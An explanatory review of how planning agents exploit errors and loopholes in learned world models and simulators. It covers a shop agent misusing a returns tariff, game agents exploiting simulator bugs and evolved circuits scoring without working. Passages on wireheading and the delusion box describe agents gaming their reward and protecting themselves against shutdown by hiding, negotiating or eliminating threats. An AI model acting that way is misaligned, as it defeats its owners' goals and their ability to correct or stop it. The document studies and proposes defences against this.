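Suppose an improved model cuts the ten model-error exploits to one and also predicts two more real loopholes, which it scores at 0.92. Four exploits now rank above the intended solutions, and three of them work. A single unchecked attempt still fails, but only because of the one remaining error. If the developers fix that error, the agent's first attempt uses a loophole, with no earlier failure to make anyone suspicious. A model that ranked every policy correctly would not be exploitable in the sense of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*,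 but it would still rank policies by the agent's reward, which may put the returns tariff first.

This argument has two exceptions. If the model doesn't represent a loophole, the agent can't plan to use it. The other exception is when the model represents the loophole and correctly predicts that using it would be unwanted.

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, is about side effects, which it defines as any real changes that a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly ask for. When people wrote planning models by hand, they usually wrote the goal at the same time, so the two fitted together. With a model learned from data, the person setting the goal may not know what the model contains. For example, the model may have no vocabulary for some effect, so nobody can directly tell the planner to avoid it. The model may also wrongly predict that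 an effect it can describe won't happen, so a plan can cause the effect even if the goal forbids it. Or an untrained user may leave common-sense requirements unstated, such as not injuring people, and expect the system to fill them in.

An agent at the shop that has no concept of a returns label won't plan to misuse one, but it could still trigger a refund by accident, because it can't foresee that one of its actions will count as a return.

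A richer vocabulary can reduce harm if the planner uses it. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Because the model represents the oil, a planner can take the animals into account even though its goal is only to reach the factory. One planner looks for a plan that keeps as many of the animals' possible goals as it can within reach, and finds one in which the truck cleans a few cells on the way. Another minimises the number of facts that the plan changes.

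Researchers wrote those example models by hand and included the relevant facts about oil, so the examples don't show that a learned model would contain those facts. The number of changed facts is also only a rough measure of harm. Using the returns tariff changes one field on each label, so it might count as more considerate than repacking 200 mugs. Klassen and colleagues suggest that systems should monitor side effects while a plan runs, as well as whether the goal is still achievable. That would catch some of the side effects missed by a live test of the invoice alone.

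The other exception, a correct prediction that the loophole is unwanted, helps only if it affects the score. If the agent foresees that the courier will audit its returns within the month and bill the shop for the difference, the returns tariff no longer looks cheaper. If it foresees only that the owner would be angry, a score based on pounds spent on delivery doesn't change. Better prediction will remove some loopholes from the top of the list, mainly those whose predicted consequences lower the agent's score. To remove the rest, someone has to include the owner's wishes in the score.

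### Success that exists only in the model

Some contributors to alignment forums have suggested that a planner might settle for success inside its model. If the agent's goal refers only to what the model predicts, even errors it has detected would give it no reason to change its plan. At the shop, such an agent might edit a spreadsheet until it showed a delivery bill of £0, then stop. The parcels would still cost £6 each to send, and the shop would be no worse off than before.

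*Wireheading as containment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using this possibility for safety. *Wireheading* means taking control of one's own reward signal instead of doing the work it is meant to reward. The essay argues that because real results are slow and unreliable, a capable enough agent will eventually prefer a simulation that it controls, without anyone setting a trap. For the containment to hold, the agent must also lose the ability to represent a next moment. Otherwise it could still plan and protect itself, and its loop of high reward would give it something very valuable to defend. The essay concedes that current hardware offers no way to make an agent unable to represent a next moment.

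A more modest version of the optimistic view appears in the comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a LessWrong post about agents that search for the plan their own grader rates highest. One commenter distinguished a grader in the world, which an agent could tamper with, from a grader in the agent's head, which only compares plans, and argued that fooling the grader in the head seems unrelated to taking dangerous actions. The post's author replied that graders are harder to make reliable in open-ended settings, where more can happen and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

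The reply explains why such errors might be common, but not why they would be dangerous. Even if the errors are unrelated to danger, the plans that exploit them are not necessarily safe, because a plan that ranks first by mistake can contain any actions, and the agent carries them out. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) illustrates how an error in a model can cause real harm with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

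The containment argument therefore doesn't apply to ordinary model-error exploits. It applies only to an agent that is satisfied by the imagined saving, and so has a reason not to act outside its spreadsheet. The agent with the Friday plan wants a lower bill from the courier and is wrong about how to get one, so it acts in the real world and delays the parcels.

Even that agent might not stay there. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, studies idealised agents that have a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An agent that maximises reward would set the box to report full reward at every step. The box is a real loophole for this agent, because it does receive the reward. It would use the box once its confidence that the box exists exceeded 1/(2−r), if not earlier, where r is the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects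 without the box. For r = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Agents designed to reach a goal or to predict their observations would also use the box, while one designed to gain knowledge would not use it consistently.

Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to change the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. They consider a simple case in which the only alternative to the original code is a dummy program that always receives zero reward, and in which the agent still receives true information alongside the fake reward. An agent that fully understands this environment gets full reward for as long as its code survives, so it behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive. They mention several ways an agent with a goal could make itself safe enough to use the box, including hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats. The argument shows that faking success can give an agent reasons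 to act, but it concerns a perfect planner under stated conditions and doesn't predict what any existing system would do.

Forum critics have asked why an agent would work to protect its future when it could collect the fake reward immediately. The answer depends on the agent's effective horizon, which its discount factor γ determines. Suppose an agent receives a fake reward of 1 at every step and has a 1% chance per step of being switched off. With γ = 0.9, it expects a discounted total of about 9.2 instead of 10, so preventing the shutdown is worth less than one step's reward. With γ = 0.99, it expects about 50 instead of 100, so prevention is worth about 50 steps' reward. An agent that gave no weight to the future would have no reason to protect itself, but it also couldn't plan long tasks, such as a week of deliveries.

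An agent might also never choose the fake reward. Hibbard argues that agents can avoid self-delusion if their goals refer to the state of the world, as their model represents it, instead of to their observations. He compares this to why he doesn't take up methamphetamine: he predicts from his own model of the world that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted the courier to charge less would see that editing a spreadsheet doesn't change what the courier charges. Hibbard adds that this approach requires an accurate model.

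Commercial pressure also works against containment. If the owner finds that her agent has spent a month improving a spreadsheet while the shop still pays its courier £1,200 a week, she will probably replace the agent with one that reduces the courier's bills.

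## Experiments with planners that search inside learned models

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters in the video game Doom. They used experience from the game to train two neural networks. One compressed each frame into a short list of numbers. The other, called M, took the current list and the agent's move, and predicted the next list and whether the player would die. Together the networks made a learned copy of the game, and the agent's small controller practised only in that copy.

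In early runs the controller scored highly by moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rounds and made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning. The controller received M's entire hidden state, the internal numbers M used to track the game, which was like letting a player read the game's memory. Every move changed the hidden state, so training could favour moves after which M predicted no fireballs.

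The trick could not work in the real game, where the game's program launches the fireballs and the player cannot put them out by moving. The controller had reached situations unlike those in M's training data, where M's predictions were wrong. Dharna and colleagues list the case among agents that exploit weaknesses in their environment, which is fair if the learned copy of the game counts as the environment, but relative to the real game, the controller exploited errors in the model.

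Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder to learn by adding randomness. M assigns probabilities to what comes next, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the copy departs from the most likely outcome. At higher temperatures, the fireballs moved less predictably. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that controllers that did well at higher temperatures generally did better in the real game.

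Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested three remedies for *planner overfitting*, in which a planner tailors its behaviour to its model's errors and so does badly in the real environment. The remedies were planning less far ahead, planning with some random actions mixed in, and choosing only among simple policies. In one test, they built a model of each small random problem from 5 to 50 short runs. The real reward had a discount factor of 0.99, but the agent did best when it planned with a lower one, as the safe horizon would suggest. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data.

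They also proved a bound that explains why restricting a planner can pay. The planner's loss is at most the sum of two terms:

- what the best allowed policy gives up compared with the best policy overall;
- twice the model's largest error about the value of any allowed policy.

Allowing fewer policies can make the first term larger and the second smaller, so the best restriction depends on how wrong the model is.

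The Doom controller searched during training. More recent experiments use planners that search each time they act, and measure the effect of searching longer.

### A longer search that loses solved problems

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* reports the most direct measurements. In its Wall task, a simulated agent has to go through a door between two rooms to reach a place shown in a goal image. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts compressed descriptions of future images, called *latent states*, rather than the images. Each plan has 25 small moves, grouped into five blocks of five, and the model predicts one latent state per block.

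The planner uses the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM, which works as follows.

1. Draw 300 plans at random from a probability distribution over moves.
2. Have the world model predict where each plan ends, and measure how far that prediction is from the goal image. This distance is the plan's *predicted cost*.
3. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Move the centre of the distribution to the average of those 30 and set its spread to match theirs.
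5. Repeat the whole cycle 30 times, then carry out the plan at the centre.

By the end, the planner has scored 9,000 plans. Step 4 centres each new batch on the plans kept from the last one, so a single overrated plan leads CEM to sample more like it. This makes CEM more exposed to the model's errors than a planner that compares a fixed list of plans.

Benchmarks usually report only whether the agent reaches the goal, often after several rounds of planning. The researchers instead ran the planner once per problem and executed the plan it had after each iteration, always from the same starting point. On 148 Wall problems, success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30. When they let the search run for 60 iterations, success dropped to 28%. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard search, but the true cost, measured from the image the simulator reached, started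 to rise after iteration 11.

CEM found a working plan at some iteration on 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them (52%). On every problem where the researchers could compare the two plans, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost, so the planner had discarded a working plan for one that exploited the model's errors.

The researchers repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a related method that averages candidate plans, giving more weight to those that score better. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, and CEM with DINO-WM had no such failures on two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and steering through a maze. So a longer search does not always replace a working plan with one that fails, even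 with the same kind of world model and planner.

The researchers traced most of the trouble on Wall to one mistake in the training data. In the recorded images the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned from both, so it predicted that each action would change the agent's position by half the true distance, and the planner exploited this error by choosing moves that were too large. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, CEM lost only 5% of its solved problems and its final success rose to 82%. The original model had passed the usual check of average prediction error, which did not reveal the mistake.

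### Why the model's scores miss the bad plans

An obvious defence is to reject plans that look suspicious. The researchers tested several warning scores on problems that CEM had solved at some point. They rated each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

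Predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. This is expected because the planner has already lowered the predicted cost of every plan it returns. Measuring whether the predicted final state looked unfamiliar did no better. The planner had searched for a predicted future close to the goal, and a realistic image of success looks familiar whether or not the plan works. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.63.

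Inspecting the planned actions helped slightly on Wall, where some moves were larger than any in the training data. Limiting moves to the range of the training data cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. The same limit did not change the share on Cube, because only 3% of the actions there were out of range. The Cube plans combined ordinary movements into sequences that the model mispredicted.

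The researchers' remedy, the *round-trip check*, compares a plan's actions with the states the model predicts for it. They trained a small network on real recordings to estimate the actions taken between two consecutive latent states. Because many sequences of five moves lead from one state to the same next state, the network estimates only the sum of the five moves.

Suppose that a plan commands moves adding up to ten units to the right, but the predicted states look like the result of moves adding up to six. The mismatch of four suggests that the model's prediction doesn't follow from the plan. The planner then ranks plans by

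adjusted cost = predicted cost + λ × mismatch,

where the mismatch is the squared difference, averaged over the blocks, and λ sets its weight. For example, with λ = 1, a false plan with a predicted cost of 2 and a mismatch of 5 scores 7, and loses to a working plan with a predicted cost of 4 and a mismatch of 1. The check never has to decide whether any single plan is false. It only has to make false plans somewhat more expensive on average while the search is still running.

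| Task | Highest success during the search | Success after 30 iterations | Solved problems lost | Success after 30 iterations with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 52% | 76% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 16% | 79% |
| TwoRoom (another door task) | 80% | 77% | 7% | 81% |

The check added at most 3.1% to planning time on Wall and Cube. Simpler remedies were less effective on Wall, where stopping the search at its best iteration gave 56% and penalising plans on which five versions of the model disagreed gave 61%. To see why the check worked, the researchers executed 50 candidate plans from a single iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. Without the check, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans also appeared in their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. With the check, the figure at iteration 20 was 80%.

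The penalty brought no significant gain on the six combinations that rarely lost a solved problem, and on one version of the block-pushing task success fell from 67% to 52%. It also would not stop a plan from exploiting a real loophole, such as the mug shop's returns tariff, because a correct prediction agrees with the planned actions and the plan receives no penalty.

### When more search helps

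A failed plan doesn't prove that the planner exploited an error in its model, because the planner may never have tried a good plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by using the planner's own model to score a known solution to each task. If the known solution scores better than every recorded candidate, the planner would have chosen it if it had tried it, so the paper calls this a *search failure*. If some candidate scores as well as the known solution or better, the paper calls this a *scoring failure*.

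The main type of failure depended on the task. On PushT, where an agent must push a T-shaped block into a marked position, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, all 67 failures were scoring failures, caused by errors in the model's predictions. The same cost function separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to the images the simulator actually reached, but only 0.54 when applied to the predicted images.

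Jia and colleagues then let CEM score four times as many plans. With DINO-WM, success on PushT rose from 62 to 70 of 96 tasks, but on Metaworld it fell from 45 to 43 of 112. With a second model, JEPA-WM, success rose on both, though the Metaworld gain could easily be due to chance. Across the two models, the larger search generally found plans with lower predicted costs on Metaworld, but these predictions had little relation to the real costs.

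Their theory helps explain the difference. If prediction errors have a typical size σ and a planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost from a fixed list of N, the real cost of its choice exceeds that of the best plan on the list by at most 2σ√(2 ln N) on average. This limit is about 8.5σ for 9,000 plans and 9.2σ for 36,000. Quadrupling the list barely changes the limit, so the size of the errors matters much more than the length of the search. The formula assumes that the errors are independent of the plans' real costs and that the list doesn't change in response to the predicted costs. CEM breaks the second assumption because it keeps moving towards plans with low predicted costs. This may be why success on Wall fell much faster than the formula would suggest.

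Jia and colleagues tested whether the type of failure depends on the model as well as the task by keeping PushT fixed and storing the model's numbers with less precision. Scoring failures made up 22% of DINO-WM's failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits.

Their finding for Wall looks harder to reconcile with the one above, but both can be true of the same search. In 19 of 25 Wall failures, a scripted path through the door had a lower predicted cost than any of CEM's final candidates, so these were search failures. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, the planner lost half of its solved Wall problems to the model's errors. A false plan can displace a working one while the search never tries a third plan that works and has an even lower predicted cost. The two teams also used different sets of Wall problems.

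Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied the amount of planning at a single decision. The planner was a small network that repeatedly revises a draft plan to lower its predicted cost. Chen tested it on PushT from eight starting scenes, each with two world models, for 16 runs. In each run, Chen replayed the same first ten commands, gave the next decision 4, 8 or 12 revisions, and gave every later decision 8. The planner succeeded in 9 of the 16 runs with 4 revisions, 8 with 8 revisions and 7 with 12. All the differences came from one scene, where extra revisions turned a success into a failure with both world models, even though they cut the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 with one model and from 21.7 to 7.5 with the other.

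This evidence is too limited to estimate how often extra planning does harm, and Chen leaves open whether the model's errors or something later in the run caused the failures. A separate comparison suggests that the planning method matters at least as much as the amount of planning. With the same world model, LePlanner, an existing learned planner, solved all 16 scenes after simulating 216 trajectories, while a variant of CEM solved 2 after simulating 73,177.

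Keeping a planner close to familiar behaviour can also beat a wide search. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues took the 30 most relevant excerpts from recorded demonstrations, averaged their movements and carried out the result without using the model. This solved 127 tasks. Carrying out the excerpt that the model rated best among the same 30 solved at most 87. Choosing with a model can still help when the candidates are sensible and the target is near. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, using a world model to choose among eight actions proposed by a trained robot policy raised success from 65% to 77%. On a smaller set of tasks, more than sixteen proposals brought no further gain.

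### What replanning adds

Replanning helped a lot on Wall. In one version of the test, each search stopped after 10 iterations and the agent could plan again from wherever it ended up. Its first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan brought the total to 88%. An agent that ends up in the wrong room can still walk to the door, so it loses only time. On Cube, replanning brought success only to 70%, compared with 64% for a single full-length search. Adding the round-trip check to replanning raised it to 81%.

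On the longer tasks in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replanning raised success only from 23% to 30% when the planner looked five steps ahead. The researchers ran sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks twenty times each, and an expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish them. Looking thirty steps ahead helped more but took six times the computation. Giving the planner nearby intermediate targets from an expert's run raised success to 76%, with the planner still looking five steps ahead.

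Most of these failures probably didn't come from exploiting model errors. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, the success rate still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. A gripper may have to move away from its target before it can grasp an object, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead rejects that detour even though it predicts every step correctly. A predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the distance over which planning worked either. The advice to plan fewer steps ahead when a model is inaccurate therefore has a drawback, because a planner whose predictions stop short of the goal has little to guide its choice of actions.

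Replanning also does not protect against damage done between two observations. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a planner as a backup for an existing robot policy. When a monitor detected an apparent stall, the planner searched a learned model for a short correction, executed part of it and returned control to the policy. In 3,000 simulated trials of ten kitchen tasks, this raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. Each trial was paired with one without the backup that was identical until the planner took over. Comparing the pairs showed that the planner had rescued 369 trials that would have failed and ruined 102 that would have succeeded.

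The robot performed slightly worse with the backup on one of the ten tasks, placing a wine bottle on a cabinet. The model predicted successful grasps of the thin bottle that did not happen, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Performance on another task with the same bottle improved by about 21 percentage points, apparently because failures in that task were easier to recover from. Crosby and colleagues note that the planner can exploit the model's errors, and that restricting its search to movements similar to recorded ones reduces but does not eliminate this problem.

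They also tried the backup planner on a physical robot arm opening a lunchbox with a cloth lid. The arm succeeded in 60% of 50 trials with the planner, up from 40% of 120 trials without it. The planner had stepped in at least once in all 20 failed trials. This doesn't show that it caused the failures, since it steps in mainly when a trial is already going badly.

### What the failed plans left behind

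| Experiment | State after a failed plan | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Doom agent | A player killed by a fireball, in a game that can restart | Performance in the game |
| *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* | An agent on the wrong side of a wall; a cube dropped far from its target | Success and distance from the goal |
| Jia and colleagues | A door half open; a block well short of its marked position | Success and distance from the goal |
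| Chen | A block turned to the right angle, with the pusher out of place | Success and final positions |
| *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* | An unfinished robot-arm task | Success |
| Crosby and colleagues | A wine bottle knocked over in simulation; a real lunchbox not properly opened within 30 seconds | Success |

None of these experiments measured damage. Most of the end states look harmless, which gives the optimistic argument some support, but that is because the simulator resets after every trial and the rooms contain little to break. In a success rate, knocking over a bottle also counts the same as standing still. The lunchbox task comes closest to including a side effect, because its goal was to open the box without spilling the contents. Crosby and colleagues report how often the robot succeeded, but not how often it spilled anything.

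The rising true cost on Wall is evidence that exploiting a model's errors can leave an agent further from its goal than a shorter search would have. But distance from the goal doesn't measure harm. A cube dropped half a metre from its target does no damage on an empty table but could do a lot next to a hot stove.

Few of the tasks contain a harmful real loophole for a planner to find, and this limitation matters more for predicting what deployed agents will do. On Wall, the score depends on reaching a place, which is what the designers wanted the agent to do. When a longer search on such a task finds only false plans, that may be because there was little else to find. The 52% figure, which is the share of solved problems that the planner lost, therefore doesn't show what proportion of exploits would fail in a richer environment.

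The closest thing to a real loophole was harmless and came from how Jia and colleagues scored tasks in a simulated kitchen. They counted a task as solved if the robot's hand and the object both ended within 5 cm of their goals. Many tasks required so little movement that a robot standing still passed 69 of 90, while the CEM planner passed 75 with one world model and 80 with another.

A small change to Cube would let it test both kinds of exploit. Researchers could stand a glass between the cube and its target and leave the glass out of the score. A plan that pushed the cube straight through the glass would reach the goal as predicted but break the glass. Researchers could execute the plan after every iteration and count both broken glasses and misplaced cubes to see which a longer search produces more often.

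## Search in simulators and on physical hardware

Planners can exploit bugs in handwritten simulators as well as errors in learned models. If researchers want a robot to repeat the simulated behaviour in a laboratory, the simulator is a world model, and a plan that depends on a bug is a model-error exploit. The same bug is a real loophole if they only want a high score inside the simulator, because the simulator is then the actual environment.

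### When the score counts inside the simulator

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes two teams of simulated agents that played hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error that makes behaviour more likely when it earns more reward. They earned reward only for hiding or finding, not for touching the objects. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to rearrange the objects to protect themselves, and after another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls.

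Later, the seekers brought a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climbed onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. According to the researchers, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground. The hiders found a different bug. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

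An earlier trick did not rely on a bug. The first version of the game had no outer boundary, so the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run away indefinitely, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the space and penalised agents for leaving it.

All three tricks were loopholes in the simulator, but they would turn out differently if wheeled robots played the game. Running away would still work in an open field. Box surfing would not, because a robot on top of a box can push only against the box, and would probably drive off the edge. The ramp would jam against the wall. Whether a trick works outside the simulator depends on whether the simulator accurately models the physics that the trick needs.

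Agents can also exploit loopholes in the software around a game. In experiments with the video game StarCraft II, researchers trained a team of agents to fight small battles, with each agent controlling one unit. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run their units out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game then handed the units to its own built-in program, which fought fairly well. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this. Rising rewards alone would not have exposed the trick, and in a setting without the built-in program, the units would have run away instead of fighting.

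A better search can find loopholes that weaker ones missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers trained agents to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agents succeeded 40% of the time, where most earlier methods had failed, but without leaving the first level. They killed and ate a yellow mould, which makes the player hallucinate, and monsters on the screen then kept changing shape until one looked like the Oracle. The scoring code counted this as finding the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that their agents did because they explored more effectively.

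Greater skill can also make a loophole unattractive. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the game Minecraft that could make an item appear in their inventory by clicking on its recipe and closing the window quickly. The reward function counted the item as obtained, but the agents couldn't use it to make anything else. Agents that started from a broad model of human play got stuck on this trick, while agents that had trained further on the opening minutes of human games made the tools properly and went on to earn larger rewards. The trick gives an immediate reward but blocks later ones, so an agent that can reach those later rewards has a reason to drop it. The hallucinated Oracle didn't have this drawback because finding her was the whole task.

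We can't estimate from these cases how often a search finds a loophole, because Dharna and colleagues selected 26 anecdotes for their surprising behaviour. That selection leaves out tricks that nobody noticed and searches that found only ordinary solutions.

### From a simulator to a robot

Robotics researchers call the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and in reality the *reality gap*. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding random noise to a simulator narrows the gap. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, and based their simulator on measurements of its sensors and motors.

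They used an *evolutionary algorithm* to find controllers for the robot. This scores a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats. Each candidate was a small neural network that turned sensor readings into wheel speeds. One task was to cover ground quickly in an arena without hitting anything, and the other was to drive towards a desk lamp.

For each task, the researchers ran five searches with no noise, five with the noise level they had measured on the real robot, and five with double that level. They then loaded the resulting networks onto the robot and scored by eye, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

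| Average match out of ten | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Driving to the lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

With five runs per cell and subjective scores, small differences mean little. But two of the failures are informative because Jakobi and colleagues worked out what went wrong.

One controller came from the simulator without noise, where the robot always turned by exactly 90 degrees. It could therefore circle the room indefinitely without using the sensors on one side. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and hit objects on that side.

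The other came from the simulator with double noise and depended on that noise to move. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the light on both sensors was too weak to register. In the simulator, random noise occasionally raised both readings enough to drive the robot forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

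Adding randomness also helped with the Doom agent's tricks. Noise weeds out plans that need exact movements, but the second controller shows that too much noise rewards plans that depend on it, so someone still has to measure how noisy the real machine is.

Jakobi and colleagues mention collisions but no damage. The robot was tiny and could hit only cardboard cylinders and wooden walls. A forklift with the same blind side could injure someone or damage what it hit.

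In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) measured how much worse gaits performed on a physical robot than in simulation. The robot had four legs and eight motors, but two numbers determined its whole gait, which was scored by the distance covered in ten seconds. The best gaits from ten searches averaged 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the robot, about a third as far. The real distances also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 425 mm compared with 55 mm in simulation. The simulator modelled slipping feet badly, and small errors mattered most for unstable gaits.

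Because the gait had only two settings, the researchers could map nearly the whole range of possibilities. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot (about 15 hours of walking) and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator had four main regions of good gaits, whereas the robot seemed to have one, and the good regions in the two maps overlapped only in a small area. The best possible distance was about 1,500 mm in both, but the gaits that scored highest in the simulator were not the best ones on the robot. Many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, but a search for the highest simulated score does not favor gaits that also work on the robot.

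The researchers' remedy, the *transferability approach*, teaches the search where the simulator is unreliable. It works as follows.

1. Run an evolutionary search in the simulator, with 40 gaits in each of 200 generations.
2. Every 20 generations, try one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest.
3. Use these few tests to predict how closely the robot's real path would match the simulated path for any other gait. The prediction uses the distance covered in simulation, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
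4. Favour gaits that combine a long simulated distance with a good predicted match.
5. At the end, pick the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted match exceeds a chosen threshold.

Mouret and colleagues argue that it is easier to learn where a simulator fails than to learn how a robot walks. For example, some gaits make a simulated robot bounce unrealistically high when it hits the ground. A simple limit on the height of the robot's centre would identify those gaits without a better model of bouncing.

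With about ten tests on the robot, the approach found gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and reality. These gaits also carried the real robot further than gaits from any of the four comparison methods. One of those methods searched directly on the robot with 20 tests, and another searched in simulation and then made ten rounds of small adjustments on the robot. However, the approach missed the best gaits both in simulation and on the robot.

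The approach resembles CMAX, which also steers a robot away from what its model gets wrong instead of repairing the model. Like the round-trip check on learned models, it would not stop a plan from exploiting a loophole that also exists in reality. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose trial did not end if it fell over. It lay down and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. If the simulator models friction about right, this gait could match reality closely and pass the filter, even though it would wear down a real robot's casing.

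The quadruped's results also weaken the claim that plans exploiting a model's errors have no effect in the real world. The gaits that performed best in simulation still moved the real robot an average of 41 cm in ten seconds. The shortfall was harmless on a laboratory floor, but a robot that was supposed to cross a road in that time would still be in the road.

### Trying every candidate on the machine

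A search that tests every candidate on the real machine has no simulator to exploit, but it has other drawbacks. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) lists three for robots: there is time for only a limited number of tests, the hardware wears out, and the robot can break while trying bad movements. The damage can therefore happen during the search, before anyone has chosen a plan to use.

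Electronic circuits are faster to test and harder to break. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a circuit board with ten transistors and switches that let a computer rewire them. Layzell wanted an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, in this case at 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz). Engineers usually set the timing of such a circuit with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he left them out.

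The computer wired up each candidate, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and took 20 readings at intervals of a tenth of a millisecond. The whole measurement covered 2 milliseconds. If the average frequency was above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, f_target is 25 kHz and k is a constant. The second term is largest when every reading is 25 kHz. If the readings average 25 kHz but the lowest is 80% of the highest, the term is a fifth below its maximum. At 60 Hz or below, the score was a alone, so that the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply would not count as oscillation.

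Ten transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so early searches that rewarded only oscillation had no promising circuits to improve. Layzell therefore used the term a to reward any output, even noise.

Half of the 20 searches produced true oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably, and an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. The radio signals stayed steady long enough to earn a good score because a 2-millisecond measurement covers only 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

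A longer measurement might have exposed the circuits as receivers, just as an end-of-month audit could expose the mug shop's returns tariff. Without such a check, the loophole worked on the actual board, and the circuits did what the score rewarded although they were useless as oscillators.

The algorithm had no representation of radio waves, aerials or computers. It rewired the board, read the score and kept the circuits that scored well. An agent that plans entirely in a model can't plan to use a loophole that the model leaves out, but an agent can still find one by chance when it tries things in the real world. A simulator might well have left out such possibilities. When the researchers simulated the true oscillators, with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

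A few receivers from one laboratory show only that this can happen. How easily it could happen elsewhere depends partly on how long each trial takes and how much damage a failure does. Setting the switches took less than a millisecond, so each candidate needed about 8 milliseconds, which allows up to about 450,000 candidates an hour. The shop's agent can test only one Friday batch a week. An agent working on software that responds instantly is closer to Layzell's situation than to the shop's, provided that its failed attempts do as little damage as his did.

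### Loopholes that stop working

A loophole that works on a real machine may depend on conditions that nobody has written down. Thompson evolved a circuit on a small corner of a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. According to Bird and Layzell, the circuit worked without the clocks or timing components that a conventional design would need. Its timing relied on a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance in the wiring. Unlike the radio receivers, the circuit did the job Thompson wanted, but in a way that normal design rules forbid.

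*The Descent Of The Man-Made*, from Christ's College, Cambridge, reports that the circuit used only 37 components, five of which were not connected, and that the same design did not work well on another chip. The circuit had worked when tested on the first chip, but anyone who used that chip as a model for the second would have made the wrong prediction.

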